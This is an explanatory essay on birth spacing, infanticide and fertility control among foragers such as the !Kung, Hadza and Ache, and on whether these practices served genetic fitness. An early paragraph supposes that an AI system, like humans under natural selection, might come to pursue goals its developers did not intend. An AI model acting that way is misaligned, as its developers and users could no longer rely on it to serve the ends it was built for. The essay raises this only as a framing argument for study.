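# Fertility control among foragers and early societies, and whether it served genetic fitness

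## How to tell adaptive birth limitation from a departure from fitness

Fertility control is any practice that reduces the number of children people bear or raise. Modern contraception is the most effective, but people used others long before it existed. They breastfed for years, abstained from sex after a birth, took drugs to end pregnancies, killed or abandoned newborns, and kept some adults from marrying. Anthropologists have recorded several of these practices among foragers (people who live mainly by hunting, gathering or fishing), and historians have traced others in ancient and early modern farming states.

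Natural selection spreads traits whose bearers leave more descendants than other people do. A woman who prevents a birth or kills a newborn gives up one possible child, but she may still end her life with more surviving children than a neighbour who reared every baby, because the extra baby would have competed with an older child for milk, food and carrying. Whether a given practice raised or lowered fitness therefore depends on how it changed the number of surviving descendants, which differs from one society to another.

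The answer also matters to an argument about artificial intelligence (AI). Writers who make this argument say that natural selection optimised humans for genetic fitness but humans later pursued other things, and that an AI system might similarly come to pursue goals its developers did not intend. An observer might have foreseen the change in humans if people had already departed from fitness before modern contraception, but otherwise the early record would have given little warning.

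### What fitness means and how researchers count it

Fitness is an organism's contribution to later generations relative to that of others. Field workers cannot follow a forager's descendants for many generations, so they usually measure lifetime reproductive success, the number of a person's children who survive to adulthood. This differs from fertility, which in demography means the number of live births. A woman with nine births and three surviving children has higher fertility but lower reproductive success than a woman with five births and four surviving children.

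Inclusive fitness is a wider measure of how much a trait adds to copies of its genes in later generations, through the bearer's own offspring and through relatives. Haig (2014), in *Interbirth intervals*, writes a mother's inclusive fitness as the sum of the prospects of her current infant (V), her other offspring (R) and her other kin on the maternal side (S). A longer interbirth interval, the time between one live birth and the mother's next, raises V and lowers R, and it may raise S if her relatives draw on the same food. Her best interval is the one at which waiting another month would add as much to V and S together as it would take from R.

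When anthropologists speak of an optimal birth interval, they generally mean the mother's, but the infant's is longer. A gene in the infant is certain to be in that infant, whereas a gene in the mother has only a one-in-two chance of having passed to it, so Haig counts V double when he calculates the best interval for the infant's genes. One proposal he builds on is that babies wake to suckle at night because suckling delays the mother's return to fertility, and so the birth of a competing sibling. *The tempo of human childhood* concludes more generally that selection does not simply maximise individual fitness among interacting kin, and that inclusive fitness differs for each member of a family.

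A population has natural fertility when its couples do not change their behaviour according to how many children they already have. Couples who abstain for two years after every birth, however many children they have, fit this definition, even though their custom keeps births well below what their bodies could produce. By contrast, couples can use the same methods to control family size. *With the Help of Kin?*, on Dutch households between 1842 and 1920, lists prolonged breastfeeding, abstinence, withdrawal and, less often, abortion as the ways married couples in north-west Europe regulated births. Their usual motive for spacing births was to control family size. Neither natural fertility nor deliberate control of family size is by definition good or bad for fitness.

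### Lack's argument from birds

The idea that fewer births can leave more descendants owes much to the ornithologist David Lack. Lawson and Borgerhoff Mulder (2016), in *The offspring quantity–quality trade-off and human fertility variation*, recount how he applied it to clutch size, the number of offspring in a single breeding attempt. Lack argued that selection works on individuals, rejecting the earlier view that birds with high death rates laid large clutches because the species needed them. A bird that lays too few eggs, or hatches more chicks than it can feed, leaves fewer descendants than its neighbours. Selection should therefore favour the clutch size that matches the largest brood parents can, on average, feed.

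Lack tested this by moving newly hatched chicks between nests. If the normal clutch is best, parents with added chicks and parents with chicks removed should both raise fewer survivors than parents left alone. Later experimenters have found this in some species, but in others the enlarged broods did best, and in a few cases the reduced broods did. This is partly because most birds breed more than once. Kestrels with enlarged broods raised more young that season but survived less well themselves, and they raised fewer young over their lifetimes.

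This reasoning rests on the quantity-quality trade-off, meaning that having more children reduces each child's prospects. The economist Gary Becker independently arrived at a similar idea to explain why richer families had fewer children. He assumed that parents get satisfaction both from the number of their children and from how well each one does. The evolutionary version predicts that parents will give up their own comfort, and even the welfare of a particular child, wherever that leaves more descendants, because only descendants count towards fitness.

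### The interval formula

Women usually bear one child at a time, so for humans the spacing of births does much of the work that clutch size does for birds. The simplest test of whether a given spacing is best uses one line of arithmetic:

surviving children = (reproductive span ÷ interbirth interval) × survival at that interval

The table applies it to two invented populations where women have a reproductive span of 240 months. As the interval between births lengthens, a child's chance of survival rises steeply in one population and hardly changes in the other.

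| Interval (months) | Births | Survival, steep curve | Surviving children | Survival, flat curve | Surviving children |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 10 | 0.35 | 3.5 | 0.60 | 6.0 |
| 36 | 6.7 | 0.60 | 4.0 | 0.65 | 4.3 |
| 48 | 5 | 0.85 | 4.25 | 0.68 | 3.4 |
| 60 | 4 | 0.90 | 3.6 | 0.70 | 2.8 |

Where child survival rises steeply with the interval between births, a woman who waits 48 months has half as many births as one who waits 24, but more surviving children. Where survival barely changes with the interval, the same wait leaves her with 2.6 fewer surviving children. The same custom can therefore be the best available in one place and greatly reduce the number of surviving children in another, so an observer who knows only the custom cannot tell which effect it has.

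The same arithmetic applies to infanticide. Suppose a woman in the steep population gives birth every 24 months and kills every second newborn. She rears five children at 48-month spacing, and 4.25 of them survive, against 3.5 if she had tried to rear all ten. A woman in the flat population who did the same would have 3.4 surviving children instead of 6.0. This calculation leaves out the effects of the wasted pregnancies, which take energy from the mother and may end the older child's milk early. Preventing a conception would therefore normally serve her better than killing a newborn, if she had a reliable way to do it.

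The steepness of the real curve depends largely on what kills children. Lawson and Borgerhoff Mulder separate deaths that more parental care could have prevented from those it could not, such as deaths from unavoidable infection, drought or war. Where most deaths are unpreventable, extra care saves few children and the curve is flatter. Survey data fit this. Lawson, Alvergne and Gibson (2012), in *The life-history trade-off between fertility and child survival*, analysed 163,827 births in 27 countries of sub-Saharan Africa and found that each additional birth to a mother lowered each of her children's odds of surviving to age five by 14 percent. The reduction ranged from 11 percent in Chad to 19 percent in Lesotho, and it tended to be larger in countries where more children survived overall.

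A 14 percent drop in the odds of a child's survival with each birth is far too small to favour having fewer children. Across the whole sample, about 5.9 children survived for each one who died. If, for illustration, that ratio held for mothers of four, such a mother would have 3.4 survivors. Four more births would lower the ratio to about 3.2 to one but leave her with 6.1 survivors. Evidence that closely spaced or numerous children die more often is therefore not enough to show that having fewer children leaves more survivors; the extra deaths must outnumber the extra births. Lawson and colleagues found that women had considerably fewer children than the number that would have maximised survivors, and inferred that child-bearing has further drawbacks that they had not measured. The formula leaves out several possible ones, including the mother's own risk of dying and her children's chances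 of marrying and having children.

Anthropologists have run versions of this test on foragers, with conflicting results. In *Some current ideas about the evolution of the human life history*, Blurton Jones, Hawkes and O'Connell contrast the !Kung of the Kalahari, whose long birth intervals came out close to the best, with the Ache of Paraguay, whose intervals were much longer than the best.

### Why early births count for more in a growing population

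The formula counts every surviving child equally, whenever it is born, which is right only when the population is constant in size. In a growing population, a child born later makes up a smaller share of the total, and its own children arrive later too, so biologists discount each birth by the population's growth rate. At 2 percent a year, a child born ten years later counts for about 0.82 of a child born now. A woman who marries young and has four surviving children therefore nearly matches one who marries ten years later and has five, since those five count for about 4.1. In a shrinking population, later births count for more than earlier ones.

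The correction makes little difference to the table above, because women at every birth interval in it spread their births evenly over the same twenty years. It matters when a custom delays marriage, or when couples have their children early and then stop. As a rough indication of the size of the effect, *Eco-evolutionary dynamics in a contemporary human population* reports that a woman's age at first birth accounted for 15.9 percent of the variation in how much individual women contributed to population growth over 108 years.

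Researchers have not settled on a measure of fitness. The geneticist Ronald Fisher described a person's reproductive value as a contribution to the ancestry of future generations, but his formula discounts births by population growth. *Defining fitness in an uncertain world* points out that the description and the formula agree only when growth is zero. The choice of measure can also change a model's predictions. Blurton Jones and colleagues note that modellers who maximised the total number of offspring concluded that faster growth in childhood should go with later maturity, whereas a model of the Ache that maximised the rate of increase predicted the opposite.

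### Four readings of a low number of births

When a society has few births or kills many newborns, there are four possible explanations. The practice may have raised fitness. The low number of births may have been a by-product of disease or hunger, without anyone deliberately limiting them. A mechanism that usually served people well may have misfired. Or the practice may have been a divergence, meaning behaviour that regularly leaves fewer long-run descendants than an alternative available to the same people.

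Showing that a practice raised fitness requires a survival curve or a count of descendants that puts the practice at or near the best outcome. A plausible story about burdened mothers is not enough, because the same story could be told about the flat population in the table.

Low fertility is easier to recognise as a by-product when disease causes it. Infections that scar the reproductive tract leave some women childless and end the childbearing of others early, whereas in other populations nearly all women have children at wide and regular gaps. Blurton Jones and colleagues report the suggestion that such infections, rather than any form of restraint, explain why !Kung numbers stayed level. The effects of hunger are harder to classify. Undernutrition, heavy work and long breastfeeding all make conception less likely, and Lawson and Borgerhoff Mulder think this is probably an evolved safeguard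 for the mother and her existing children. If so, the response may serve fitness even though no one has decided to limit births.

In theory, evolved responses should sometimes lower fitness. A choice's effect on fitness may not appear for generations, so organisms have to rely on what Lawson and Borgerhoff Mulder call imperfect proxies, cues that were associated with fitness in the past. A mother who abandons a newborn in a drought that ends a month later has lost a child through a response that may have raised women's fitness in most droughts. Environments can also change faster than selection can adjust the response, which biologists call adaptive lag.

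Misfire and divergence overlap, because one describes a mechanism and the other a result. Low fertility in industrial countries is plausibly both. In a large Swedish cohort born as family sizes were falling, small families were associated with better schooling and higher incomes over four generations, but descendants did not survive or reproduce well enough to offset the smaller number of births. Lawson and Borgerhoff Mulder attribute this to lag in the mechanisms that govern fertility. For earlier societies, the practical way to tell the two apart is by how long the behavior persists. An occasional error in a bad year is only a misfire, while a settled custom that leaves its followers with fewer descendants generation after generation is a divergence, whatever caused it.

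A custom departs from fitness only if the people who followed it could have left more descendants by doing something else. If a younger son without land could not have fed a family, he gave up few children by staying single, and his landed brother's number of children is the wrong comparison. A shortfall from a calculated optimum also does not prove much by itself, because wild birds show one too. Winder, Simons and Burke (2025), in *No evidence for a trade-off between reproduction and survival in a meta-analysis*, projected lifetime reproductive output for several species and found that individuals laying slightly more than their species' average would have slightly higher output. Few people would take this as evidence that birds' breeding no longer serves fitness, since the projections more likely omit some disadvantages of laying more eggs, or selection near the optimum is too weak to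 matter.

### Motive and outcome

None of the four readings depends on what people thought they were doing. Blurton Jones (2016) opens *Inter-birth intervals* with two remarks from foragers. According to a !Kung saying, a woman who bears one child after another, like an animal, has a permanent backache. An Ache woman recalled being told that she would not have enough milk for her older child. Neither remark is about descendants. Wanting to avoid backache and to feed an older child are proxy motives, desires that tended to serve fitness without aiming at it. If the survival curve was steep, women who acted on them may have ended up with as many surviving children as if they had tried to maximize that number.

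Evidence of motive therefore cannot show whether limiting births was adaptive or a departure from fitness. A woman who says she wants rest may not be departing from fitness, and a father who wants many heirs may still leave fewer descendants than his neighbours. Haig warns against confusing what people desire with what selection "favours", and gives an example in which the two seem to differ. Women often conceive sooner after a birth than they wish to. If selection set when fertility returns after a birth, the interval women want must be longer than the one that maximised their fitness. This inference is reasonable but not secure. Well-fed women tend to become fertile again sooner, so some of the difference between the interval women want and the one their bodies allow may come from recent diets rather than a long-standing conflict.

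### Why better-off mothers distort the comparison

A researcher draws a survival curve by comparing women who spaced their births differently, but those women also differ in other ways. A healthy, well-fed mother might bear a child every two years and lose few of them, while a mother who is often hungry might bear one every four years and lose half. Plotted together, their results would make short intervals look good for children. This problem is called phenotypic correlation. Better-off mothers have more children and healthier ones, so the comparison hides the losses each mother would face if she changed her own spacing. *Intraspecific Variation in Parental Care May Reflect Variation in Parental Quality* attributes the problem to variation in how many resources individuals acquire, which can outweigh variation in how they divide them.

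Bird studies show that the distortion can reverse a result. Winder and colleagues combined 58 experimental estimates of how brood size affects the parents' survival with 20 estimates from birds whose broods were left alone. Enlarging a brood reduced the parents' survival, whereas parents that naturally laid larger clutches survived better, and the two effects were of similar size. A biologist with only the natural observations would have concluded that large clutches did parents no harm.

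Researchers cannot randomly assign birth intervals to women, so they adjust for whatever they can measure. In the African surveys, Lawson and colleagues adjusted for the mother's height, schooling and household wealth, among other things, and the estimated harm from an additional birth fell from 16 percent to 14 percent. If the advantages of better-off mothers had been masking the harm, adjustment should have raised the estimate, so any masking seems to have been slight in these data, at least as far as those measures capture a mother's condition. Comparing children of the same mother goes further because it controls for everything about her that stays fixed, but it requires detailed birth histories that few forager studies and almost no ancient sources can supply.

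A child's death can also cause a short birth interval. When a baby dies, breastfeeding stops, so the mother ovulates again and her next child comes sooner. Parents may also have more children to replace the one they lost. Short intervals and child deaths therefore occur together even if short spacing harmed no one. This reverse causation makes wide spacing look more useful than it was, while phenotypic correlation makes it look less useful, and both biases can affect the same study.

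Help from relatives can also hide the harm of short birth intervals. Blurton Jones and colleagues argue that a grandmother gains more fitness by helping a daughter who has had too many children too fast than by helping one who has few, unless the second daughter has few because she lacks help. The grandmother's work keeps the closely spaced children alive, so the data show little or no harm from the short intervals. But she took on the extra burden, and another daughter may have gone without her help.

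## The !Kung and the four-year birth interval

The !Kung, who call themselves Ju/'hoansi, live in the Kalahari on both sides of the border between Botswana and Namibia. Many of them still lived by hunting and gathering in the 1960s, when researchers from the Harvard Kalahari Research Project began studying how they fed themselves and raised their children. The demographer Nancy Howell interviewed women around the Dobe waterhole about their reproductive histories and published the results in *Demography of the Dobe !Kung* (1979). Most later arguments about !Kung birth spacing draw on her interviews.

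Howell estimated that !Kung women who lived through their reproductive years had an average of about 4.7 live births, a measure called the total fertility rate. The women she counted had finished childbearing by 1968, and their births had come about four years apart. Blurton Jones and colleagues give rates of 6.2 for the Hadza, who forage in northern Tanzania, and 8.3 for the Ache. !Kung couples had no modern contraception, and mothers killed newborns in only about 1 percent of births, too few to explain the four-year gaps.

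Four-year gaps alone do not produce a total as low as 4.7. !Kung women have their first child at about 19. A woman who bears a child every four years from then until she is 35 has five children, but if she continues until 43 she has seven. Howell's figure therefore reflects an early end to childbearing as well as wide spacing, and some of the women had no children. Early stopping and wide spacing may have separate causes, and much of the later dispute was about which of them a given piece of evidence explained.

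### How breastfeeding suppresses ovulation

*Infant-feeding practices and infant survival by familial wealth in London, 1752–1812* counts nine months of pregnancy and usually two or three months of waiting to conceive as part of a birth interval. Where couples use no other method of birth control, most of the rest is the time after a birth when the mother cannot conceive. English mothers between about 1550 and 1870 had intervals of around two and a half years, so they were infertile for roughly 18 months after each birth. By the same calculation, a !Kung mother with a four-year interval was infertile for about three years.

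Lactational amenorrhoea, the suppression of ovulation and menstruation by breastfeeding, explains at least part of that time. It works in steps:

1. The infant's suckling stimulates nerves in the nipple, which carry signals to the hypothalamus, a region at the base of the brain.
2. The hypothalamus releases less gonadotropin-releasing hormone, which normally reaches the pituitary gland in regular pulses.
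3. The pituitary therefore produces less luteinizing hormone.
4. Without enough luteinizing hormone, the egg-bearing follicles in the ovary do not mature fully and produce little oestradiol.
5. The surge of luteinizing hormone that would release an egg does not occur, so the woman does not ovulate or menstruate.

The contraceptive effect of breastfeeding weakens as an infant feeds less often. British clinical guidance quoted in *Factors associated with short birth interval in low- and middle-income countries* describes breastfeeding as highly effective contraception only for women who gave birth less than six months ago, are breastfeeding fully and have not menstruated since the birth. Breastfeeding could therefore explain three years of infertility only if !Kung women nursed in an unusual way.

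Melvin Konner and Carol Worthman thought the timing of !Kung feeds was unusual. *Nursing Frequency, Gonadal Function, and Birth Spacing* (1980) reports their observations of 17 !Kung mothers and their infants, and of hormone levels in the mothers' blood. Throughout the day, the infants nursed for a couple of minutes at a time, with about 13 minutes between bouts. They slept beside their mothers and also fed at night. Mothers who nursed at shorter intervals had lower levels of oestradiol and progesterone, consistent with less active ovaries. Konner and Worthman proposed that frequent short feeds renew the hormonal signal before it fades, so that even a toddler who takes little milk can keep his mother infertile.

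With only 17 mothers, the correlation is suggestive at best. A child nurses less often as it grows, but over the same months its mother may also regain weight or need to produce less milk. Observations like these cannot show which change restarted her ovarian activity.

### Energy as a rival explanation

Five years later, in *Hunter-gatherer energetics and fertility*, Bentley (1985) argued that neither nursing nor poor nutrition and health was enough to explain the low fertility of !Kung women. Studies of athletes had found that heavy training could disrupt or stop menstruation. Bentley suggested that the long walks and heavy loads of gathering had a similar effect on !Kung women, which might also help explain low fertility in other mobile foragers.

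Claudia Valeggia and Peter Ellison later studied a population that could help separate the effects of nursing on fertility from those of energy supply. Toba women in Formosa, a province of northern Argentina, nursed their infants on demand by day and night, but they lived in a settled community and were well fed. Their periods returned about ten months after a birth on average, far sooner than the !Kung evidence would suggest if nursing frequency set the timing. Valeggia and Ellison also measured C-peptide, a by-product of insulin production that rises when the body has energy to spare. Each woman's C-peptide level recovered before her cycles resumed. They concluded that the energy a mother has left after making milk largely determines when she becomes fertile again.

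Evidence from another primate is consistent with this. *Weaning Age in Yunnan Snub‐Nosed Monkeys* reports that females who nursed longer also had longer birth intervals, but could conceive before weaning the previous infant. It attributes the longer intervals more to the energy that nursing takes from the mother than to suckling suppressing ovulation.

The Toba evidence shows that frequent nursing is not enough to produce three years of infertility in a well-fed woman. Nursing could still have mattered in a small, hard-working woman, since producing milk is one of the largest demands on a mother's energy. !Kung women were among the smallest of modern foragers, walked long distances and nursed for years, so frequent nursing and limited energy probably both reduced their fertility. The data on body size from other foragers are mixed. Heavier Ache women had their next child sooner, but Blurton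 Jones found no sign that larger Hadza women had more children.

Neither mechanism shows whether the interval was good for fitness. A delay caused by low energy may be either a sign of strain or an evolved safeguard, as Lawson and Borgerhoff Mulder suspect.

### Why an infant gains from a longer wait

The infant helps set the interval by suckling. Haig calculated that the best birth interval for an infant is longer than the best one for its mother. This applies directly to the !Kung, whose children could nurse many times an hour and throughout the night.

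Haig finds evidence for this conflict in two rare disorders. Both involve imprinted genes, which are active only when inherited from a particular parent. Infants with Prader–Willi syndrome lack the father's copy of a cluster of these genes on chromosome 15. They suckle weakly and rarely wake to feed. Infants with Angelman syndrome lack the mother's copy and wake often at night. Haig infers that genes from the father promote suckling and night waking, while genes from the mother reduce them.

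The difference makes sense if women sometimes had children by more than one man. A gene that an infant received from its mother has an even chance of being in her next child, whoever the father is, but a gene from the infant's father has no such chance if another man fathers that child. Genes from the father therefore lose less when the next birth comes late. Husbands do not necessarily want longer intervals than their wives, because a man who may lose his wife to a rival can gain from having another child with her soon. Haig complains that colleagues have confused the claim about the infant's genes with a claim about husbands.

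More speculatively, Haig suggests that fetal cells that enter the mother, where they can survive for decades, might interfere with later pregnancies. He offers no direct evidence that they delay births. The imprinting disorders are better evidence that a conflict exists, but they can't be used to estimate how many months infants have added to the interval. If !Kung infants had largely won this conflict, birth intervals should have been longer than the interval that would have given mothers the most surviving children. Testing this requires an independent estimate of that interval.

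### The load model

Such an estimate came from Richard Lee's work on what women carried. Hawkes, O'Connell and Blurton Jones (2018), in *Hunter-gatherer studies and human evolution*, recall that Lee reported in a 1972 chapter that !Kung mothers carried their children everywhere from birth to age four. He calculated the weight of children a mother would have to carry each year at different birth intervals. Many anthropologists then thought that foragers limited births for the good of the group. Nicholas Blurton Jones, who had studied bird behaviour at Oxford, and Richard Sibly saw that they could use Lee's figures to ask Lack's question instead: which interval would leave an individual mother with the most surviving children?

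Their 1978 model added the weight of food to the weight of the children. A woman who gathered had to bring home enough for herself, more if she was nursing, and enough for every child who could not yet feed itself. The table shows why the burden depends strongly on spacing. It assumes, for simplicity, that no children die, that a mother carries each child until its fourth birthday, and that children depend on adults for food until they are twelve.

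| Interval (months) | Children carried | Children under twelve to feed |
|---|---|---|
| 24 | Two at all times | 6 |
| 36 | Two for one year in every three, otherwise one | 4 |
| 48 | One at all times | 3 |
| 60 | One for four years in every five, otherwise none | 2 or 3 |

With a four-year interval instead of a two-year one, a mother no longer has to carry a second child and has half as many children to feed. Waiting a fifth year relieves her much less but still reduces the number of births. Blurton Jones and Sibly used the actual weights of children and food to calculate that a four-year interval maximised the number of a mother's children likely to survive.

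The model depends on conditions specific to the Kalahari. The mongongo nut, a staple food, grows in groves far from water and needs long processing. Blurton Jones and colleagues roughly estimate that a woman's seven hours of work on these nuts, including the walk, supplied a day's food for only 2.5 to 3.5 people, counting herself. Her children could do little to help. In Blurton Jones, Hawkes and O'Connell, *The global process and local ecology*, !Kung informants explain that children who foraged alone could get lost in the flat landscape, and that some had died this way. Children who went with adults became tired and thirsty and wanted to go home. The researchers calculated that children helped their mothers just as much by staying in camp and cracking nuts, unless they could carry home a heavy load.

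Raymond Hames and Patricia Draper (2004) asked whether Ju/'hoansi daughters acted as "helpers at the nest", a term from bird studies for young that help to rear their siblings. According to a summary by the website Peaceful Societies, they concluded that daughters did not really fill this role when the Ju/'hoansi lived by foraging. The model therefore does not seem to overstate the mother's burden badly by leaving out children's help, although husbands and grandmothers also brought in food.

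### Testing the predicted interval against child deaths

A model can produce the observed interval because its makers chose convenient assumptions. In *Bushman Birth Spacing: A Test for Optimal Interbirth Intervals* (1986), Blurton Jones therefore tested the model against Howell's reproductive histories. He used it to calculate how heavy a load each interval would have imposed on the mother, and found that children died more often where the predicted load was heavier. When he put the survival expected at each interval into the interval formula, the usual interval of about four years gave the most survivors.

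*Postpartum depression and mother–offspring conflict over maternal investment* cites a fall in !Kung infant mortality from over 70 percent to around 10 percent as the birth interval lengthens from two years to four. At those rates, a woman with 20 reproductive years would have fewer than three surviving infants from ten births at two-year intervals, but an average of 4.5 from five births at four-year intervals. The shorter interval would produce at least as many survivors only if infant mortality were 55 percent or lower.

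Those figures look too extreme to take literally. About 22 percent of Hadza infants die, which is normal for a forager population, so a rate above 70 percent needs an explanation beyond the birth of another sibling. Very short intervals were uncommon among the !Kung, and the sample was small. Howell's table of marriages covers only 165 women aged fifteen and over. A few deaths in one or two families could have changed the curve considerably at the shortest intervals. Some deaths may also have caused short intervals rather than resulted from them.

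Borgerhoff Mulder (2017), in *Review of Demography and Evolutionary Ecology of Hadza Hunter-Gatherers*, reports that Blurton Jones himself later listed several flaws in the !Kung work. His newer methods indicate what the earlier work lacked. He controlled for the age of the child whose survival he was studying, since a newborn and a four-year-old face different risks. He examined the intervals before and after that child together, because a woman who has one short interval may well have another. He also allowed for lasting differences between mothers.

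Correcting these problems could raise or lower the estimate, because reverse causation and differences between mothers bias it in opposite directions. The 1986 result was good evidence that close spacing endangered the children of foraging !Kung, but weaker evidence that the best interval was exactly four years rather than, say, three and a half.

### What happened when groups settled

If a heavy load kept the interval long, births should have come closer together when women carried less. During the 1960s and 1970s, more !Kung families were settling near herders' cattle posts, where they could get milk and grain. Lee reported in *The !Kung San* (1979) that women in the more settled camps had intervals of roughly three years, compared with nearly four for those who moved more often.

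The shorter intervals among settled women fit the load model and the other explanations alike. A settled woman walked less and probably ate better, so Bentley would expect her to become fertile sooner. Cow's milk and soft porridge can replace some breastfeeds, which would have the same effect through the suckling mechanism. The change does rule out a rigid four-year custom, because intervals shortened within a few years after women settled, as they should have if women's bodies were responding to conditions.

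Settlement does not explain every difference in fertility between foragers, however. Borgerhoff Mulder notes that fertility among the Ache, Hadza and !Kung is not associated with mobility. The Ache moved camp almost every day and had the highest fertility of the three. How often a group moves is therefore a poor measure of the burden in the model, which depends on how much food and how many children a mother must carry, and how far.

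### Do larger families do better?

In *Fitness and Fertility among Kalahari !Kung* (1988), Renee Pennington and Henry Harpending challenged this result, finding that women with more births also had more surviving children. If an extra birth usually added to the number of survivors, !Kung women with few births were apparently having fewer children than would have maximised their reproductive success.

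Their finding is a serious objection to the idea that low fertility as such was best, but it does not directly test the spacing of births, because women also have few children for other reasons. One woman may have had four children at wide intervals, while another had two at short intervals and then became sterile. The second woman has fewer births and probably fewer survivors, whatever effect her spacing had. If many women were like her, total births and survivors would rise together across the population even if every mother who shortened her intervals lost more children than she gained.

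Blurton Jones and colleagues point out that the large samples Pennington and Harpending used included women who got their food in different ways. A woman with access to milk from herds could space her births closely at less risk than one who relied on mongongo nuts, so combining the two groups would make close spacing look safer than it was for foragers. The sample was better suited to finding the average relationship among !Kung women than to testing a model of mothers who fed their families by foraging.

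In *Birth order, sibling investment, and fertility among Ju/’Hoansi*, Draper and Hames (2000) found that people born late in their families had more children than people born early. The number of older siblings and the total number of siblings predicted a person's fertility even more strongly than birth order. One would expect the opposite if growing up in a large family permanently weakened children or reduced their chances of marrying.

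The result helps fill a gap in the interval test, which counted survivors, not grandchildren. If children from large families had gone on to have fewer children themselves, the test would have underestimated the benefit of wide spacing, but Draper and Hames found no sign that they did. However, they studied only people who had reached adulthood, so the study cannot show whether close spacing killed young children, such as a two-year-old displaced by a new baby. Fertility may also run in families because relatives share health, territory or habits. And a person can have many siblings without close spacing if the mother started having children early and continued late.

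### Infection and the early end of childbearing

Harpending argued instead, in *Infertility and Forager Demography* (1994), that the !Kung had low fertility because sexually transmitted infections had made many women sterile. He thought the infections had become much more common when larger numbers of herders arrived in the 1950s.

Some evidence supports this. Ten percent of older !Kung women reported never having borne a child, compared with 2.5 percent of older Hadza women in 1990. Other women had children and then stopped early. The neighbouring Herero herders also had low fertility early in the century, which Harpending took as a sign of infection in the region. But Blurton Jones and colleagues object that there is no direct evidence of venereal disease for that period, while there is good evidence that the Herero were suffering extreme hardship after a cattle plague and a lost war with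 the Germans.

Blurton Jones replied to Harpending in the same year. He separated women who lived by foraging from the rest and estimated their total fertility at 5.05, which he thought disease had not affected. This is a little higher than Howell's 4.7 but well below the Hadza figure. A woman who gave birth every four years from 19 to 35 would have five children, almost exactly the 5.05 he estimated. Stopping at 35 need not mean infection, since Borgerhoff Mulder reports that Hadza women also tend to stop at around that age.

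A woman aged 45 in 1968 was about thirty when the herders came in larger numbers. An infection she caught then could have ended her childbearing early, but it could not have lengthened the gaps between the children she already had. Infection can also delay conception without preventing it, but if the usual wait is two or three months, even doubling it adds very little to a four-year interval. Only a severe loss of fertility or repeated miscarriages would add the year and a half that separates !Kung intervals from the historical English ones.

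Infection is therefore a plausible reason why some women had no children or stopped having them early, but it does not explain the usual interval between births well. Blurton Jones and colleagues accept that disease is still a plausible, though relatively untested, explanation of low !Kung fertility. Blood tests for past syphilis or gonorrhoea could strengthen the case, but a negative result would not rule out other infections that are harder to identify.

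### The Hadza as a second test

Blurton Jones also tested the argument on the Hadza, using data he had collected for the purpose. The Hadza live in savanna with many of the same plants and animals as the Kalahari, but their children can provide much more of their own food than !Kung children can. Hadza children aged five to ten gather 200 to 600 kilocalories an hour and supply a third to a half of their own needs. Adults also gather more. A woman gathering baobab fruit for seven hours can feed six to eight people, by the same rough estimate that gave 2.5 to 3.5 for mongongo nuts.

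A Hadza mother who has another baby therefore puts her older children at less risk than a !Kung mother would. Blurton Jones and his colleagues predicted that Hadza women would have more births, and they do. Blurton Jones (2024), in *Controversies and Unfinished Business in Hadza Demography and Evolutionary Ecology*, gives a total fertility rate of 6.1, based on fieldwork between 1985 and 2000 that included reproductive histories from 227 women. The !Kung rate is below the 95 percent confidence range for the Hadza. Time spent in villages does not explain the difference, because the Hadza who lived most fully in the bush had a younger age structure than the rest, which usually indicates higher fertility.

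A comparison of two populations can fit many explanations, including Harpending's, since the Hadza also seem to have had less infertility. Variation among Hadza women is stronger evidence. Blurton Jones repeated his original analysis and added two newer ones that dealt with the flaws in the !Kung study. Borgerhoff Mulder reports that in all three, Hadza women spaced their births optimally. Children who were large for their age were less likely to die, but each further gain in size reduced the risk by less. Such diminishing returns make it worthwhile for a mother to feed one child up to a point and then have another.

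Some of the Hadza findings fit less easily. Women who had children quickly when young continued to do so, with no evidence that they wore themselves out. This suggests that differences between women in health or help remained important, as expected from the phenotypic-correlation problem. There were also more short intervals than the analysis predicted. Blurton Jones traced part of the excess to doubtful records and part to a conflict between parents. A Hadza father becomes less likely over time to still be married to the same woman, so he may gain from having another child with her sooner than she would.

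This explanation of the short intervals is possible but unproven. *What do men want?* uses simple models to show that either husbands or wives may prefer the longer interval, and argues that researchers too readily assume men can find new partners. Many Hadza remarry, so the assumption is more reasonable among them than in most places. Grandmothers could also matter. Women with a living mother did not have shorter intervals, but when they did have a short one, both children were more likely to survive.

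If infants had won their conflict with their mothers, the excess should have been in long intervals. Among the Hadza it was in short ones, although this does not rule out a smaller influence by infants that other pressures concealed. Hadza birth rates fell in years without rain and rose at temporary settlements, so fertility followed the food supply over short periods.

### Which reading fits the !Kung

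For women who lived by foraging, the four-year interval seems to have raised fitness, or at least come close to the best available. Blurton Jones predicted it from the loads mothers carried before he compared it with child deaths, and a similar analysis worked for the Hadza, with better data and a different ecology. The conclusion applies to a range of intervals around four years, because survival curves are usually fairly flat near their peak and the !Kung sample was too small to distinguish neighbouring values.

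The low total number of births needs a second explanation. Disease probably left some !Kung women with fewer children than they would otherwise have had. This part of the pattern is a by-product of disease, and no one has shown that the women or their relatives benefited from it.

To show that the !Kung did not maximize their genetic fitness, one would need evidence that foraging women who shortened their birth intervals left more surviving children than similar women who did not. Pennington and Harpending came closest to providing it, but their count did not separate the effects of spacing from those of sterility, or foragers from women who had other food. There was also little deliberate restraint to explain. !Kung mothers who complained of backache may have welcomed long gaps between births, but the gaps resulted mostly from their physiology and their children's suckling.

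## The Ache, the Ayoreo and the killing of newborns by foragers

!Kung births were about four years apart, so few mothers had a new baby while an older child still needed milk. Foragers elsewhere had more births, and some killed many more children. Much of the best evidence comes from the Ache, who hunted and gathered in the forests of eastern Paraguay until the 1970s. Kim Hill and Magdalena Hurtado reconstructed Ache births and deaths in *Ache Life History* (1996). Their results fit the idea that foragers spaced births to raise the most children less well than the !Kung evidence does.

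### The Ache before settlement

Hill and Hurtado had no written records of forest life. According to Blurton Jones and colleagues, they interviewed Ache people between 1977 and 1995 and carefully linked the interviews, which let them compare different relatives' memories. The forest period ended in 1971. Epidemics then reduced the population from 544 in 1970 to 338 in 1976, so most of what Hill and Hurtado learned about forest life came from the survivors. If a disease killed a whole family, its children may be missing from the record.

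The total fertility rate of the forest Ache was 8.3. Hewlett (1991), in *Demography and Childcare in Preindustrial Societies*, gives 7.8, based on earlier work by Hill and others. Both figures are well above his average of 5.4 for mobile foragers. He reports that 21 percent of Ache children died in their first year and 42 percent before they were fifteen. At those rates, a woman with 7.8 births would have had about 4.5 children survive to fifteen.

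According to the figures usually quoted from Hill and Hurtado's book, Ache adults killed about 14 percent of the group's boys and 23 percent of its girls before the age of ten. If these figures and Hewlett's describe the same children, killing accounted for more than two-fifths of child deaths. Some victims were newborns, but many were older children who had lost a parent.

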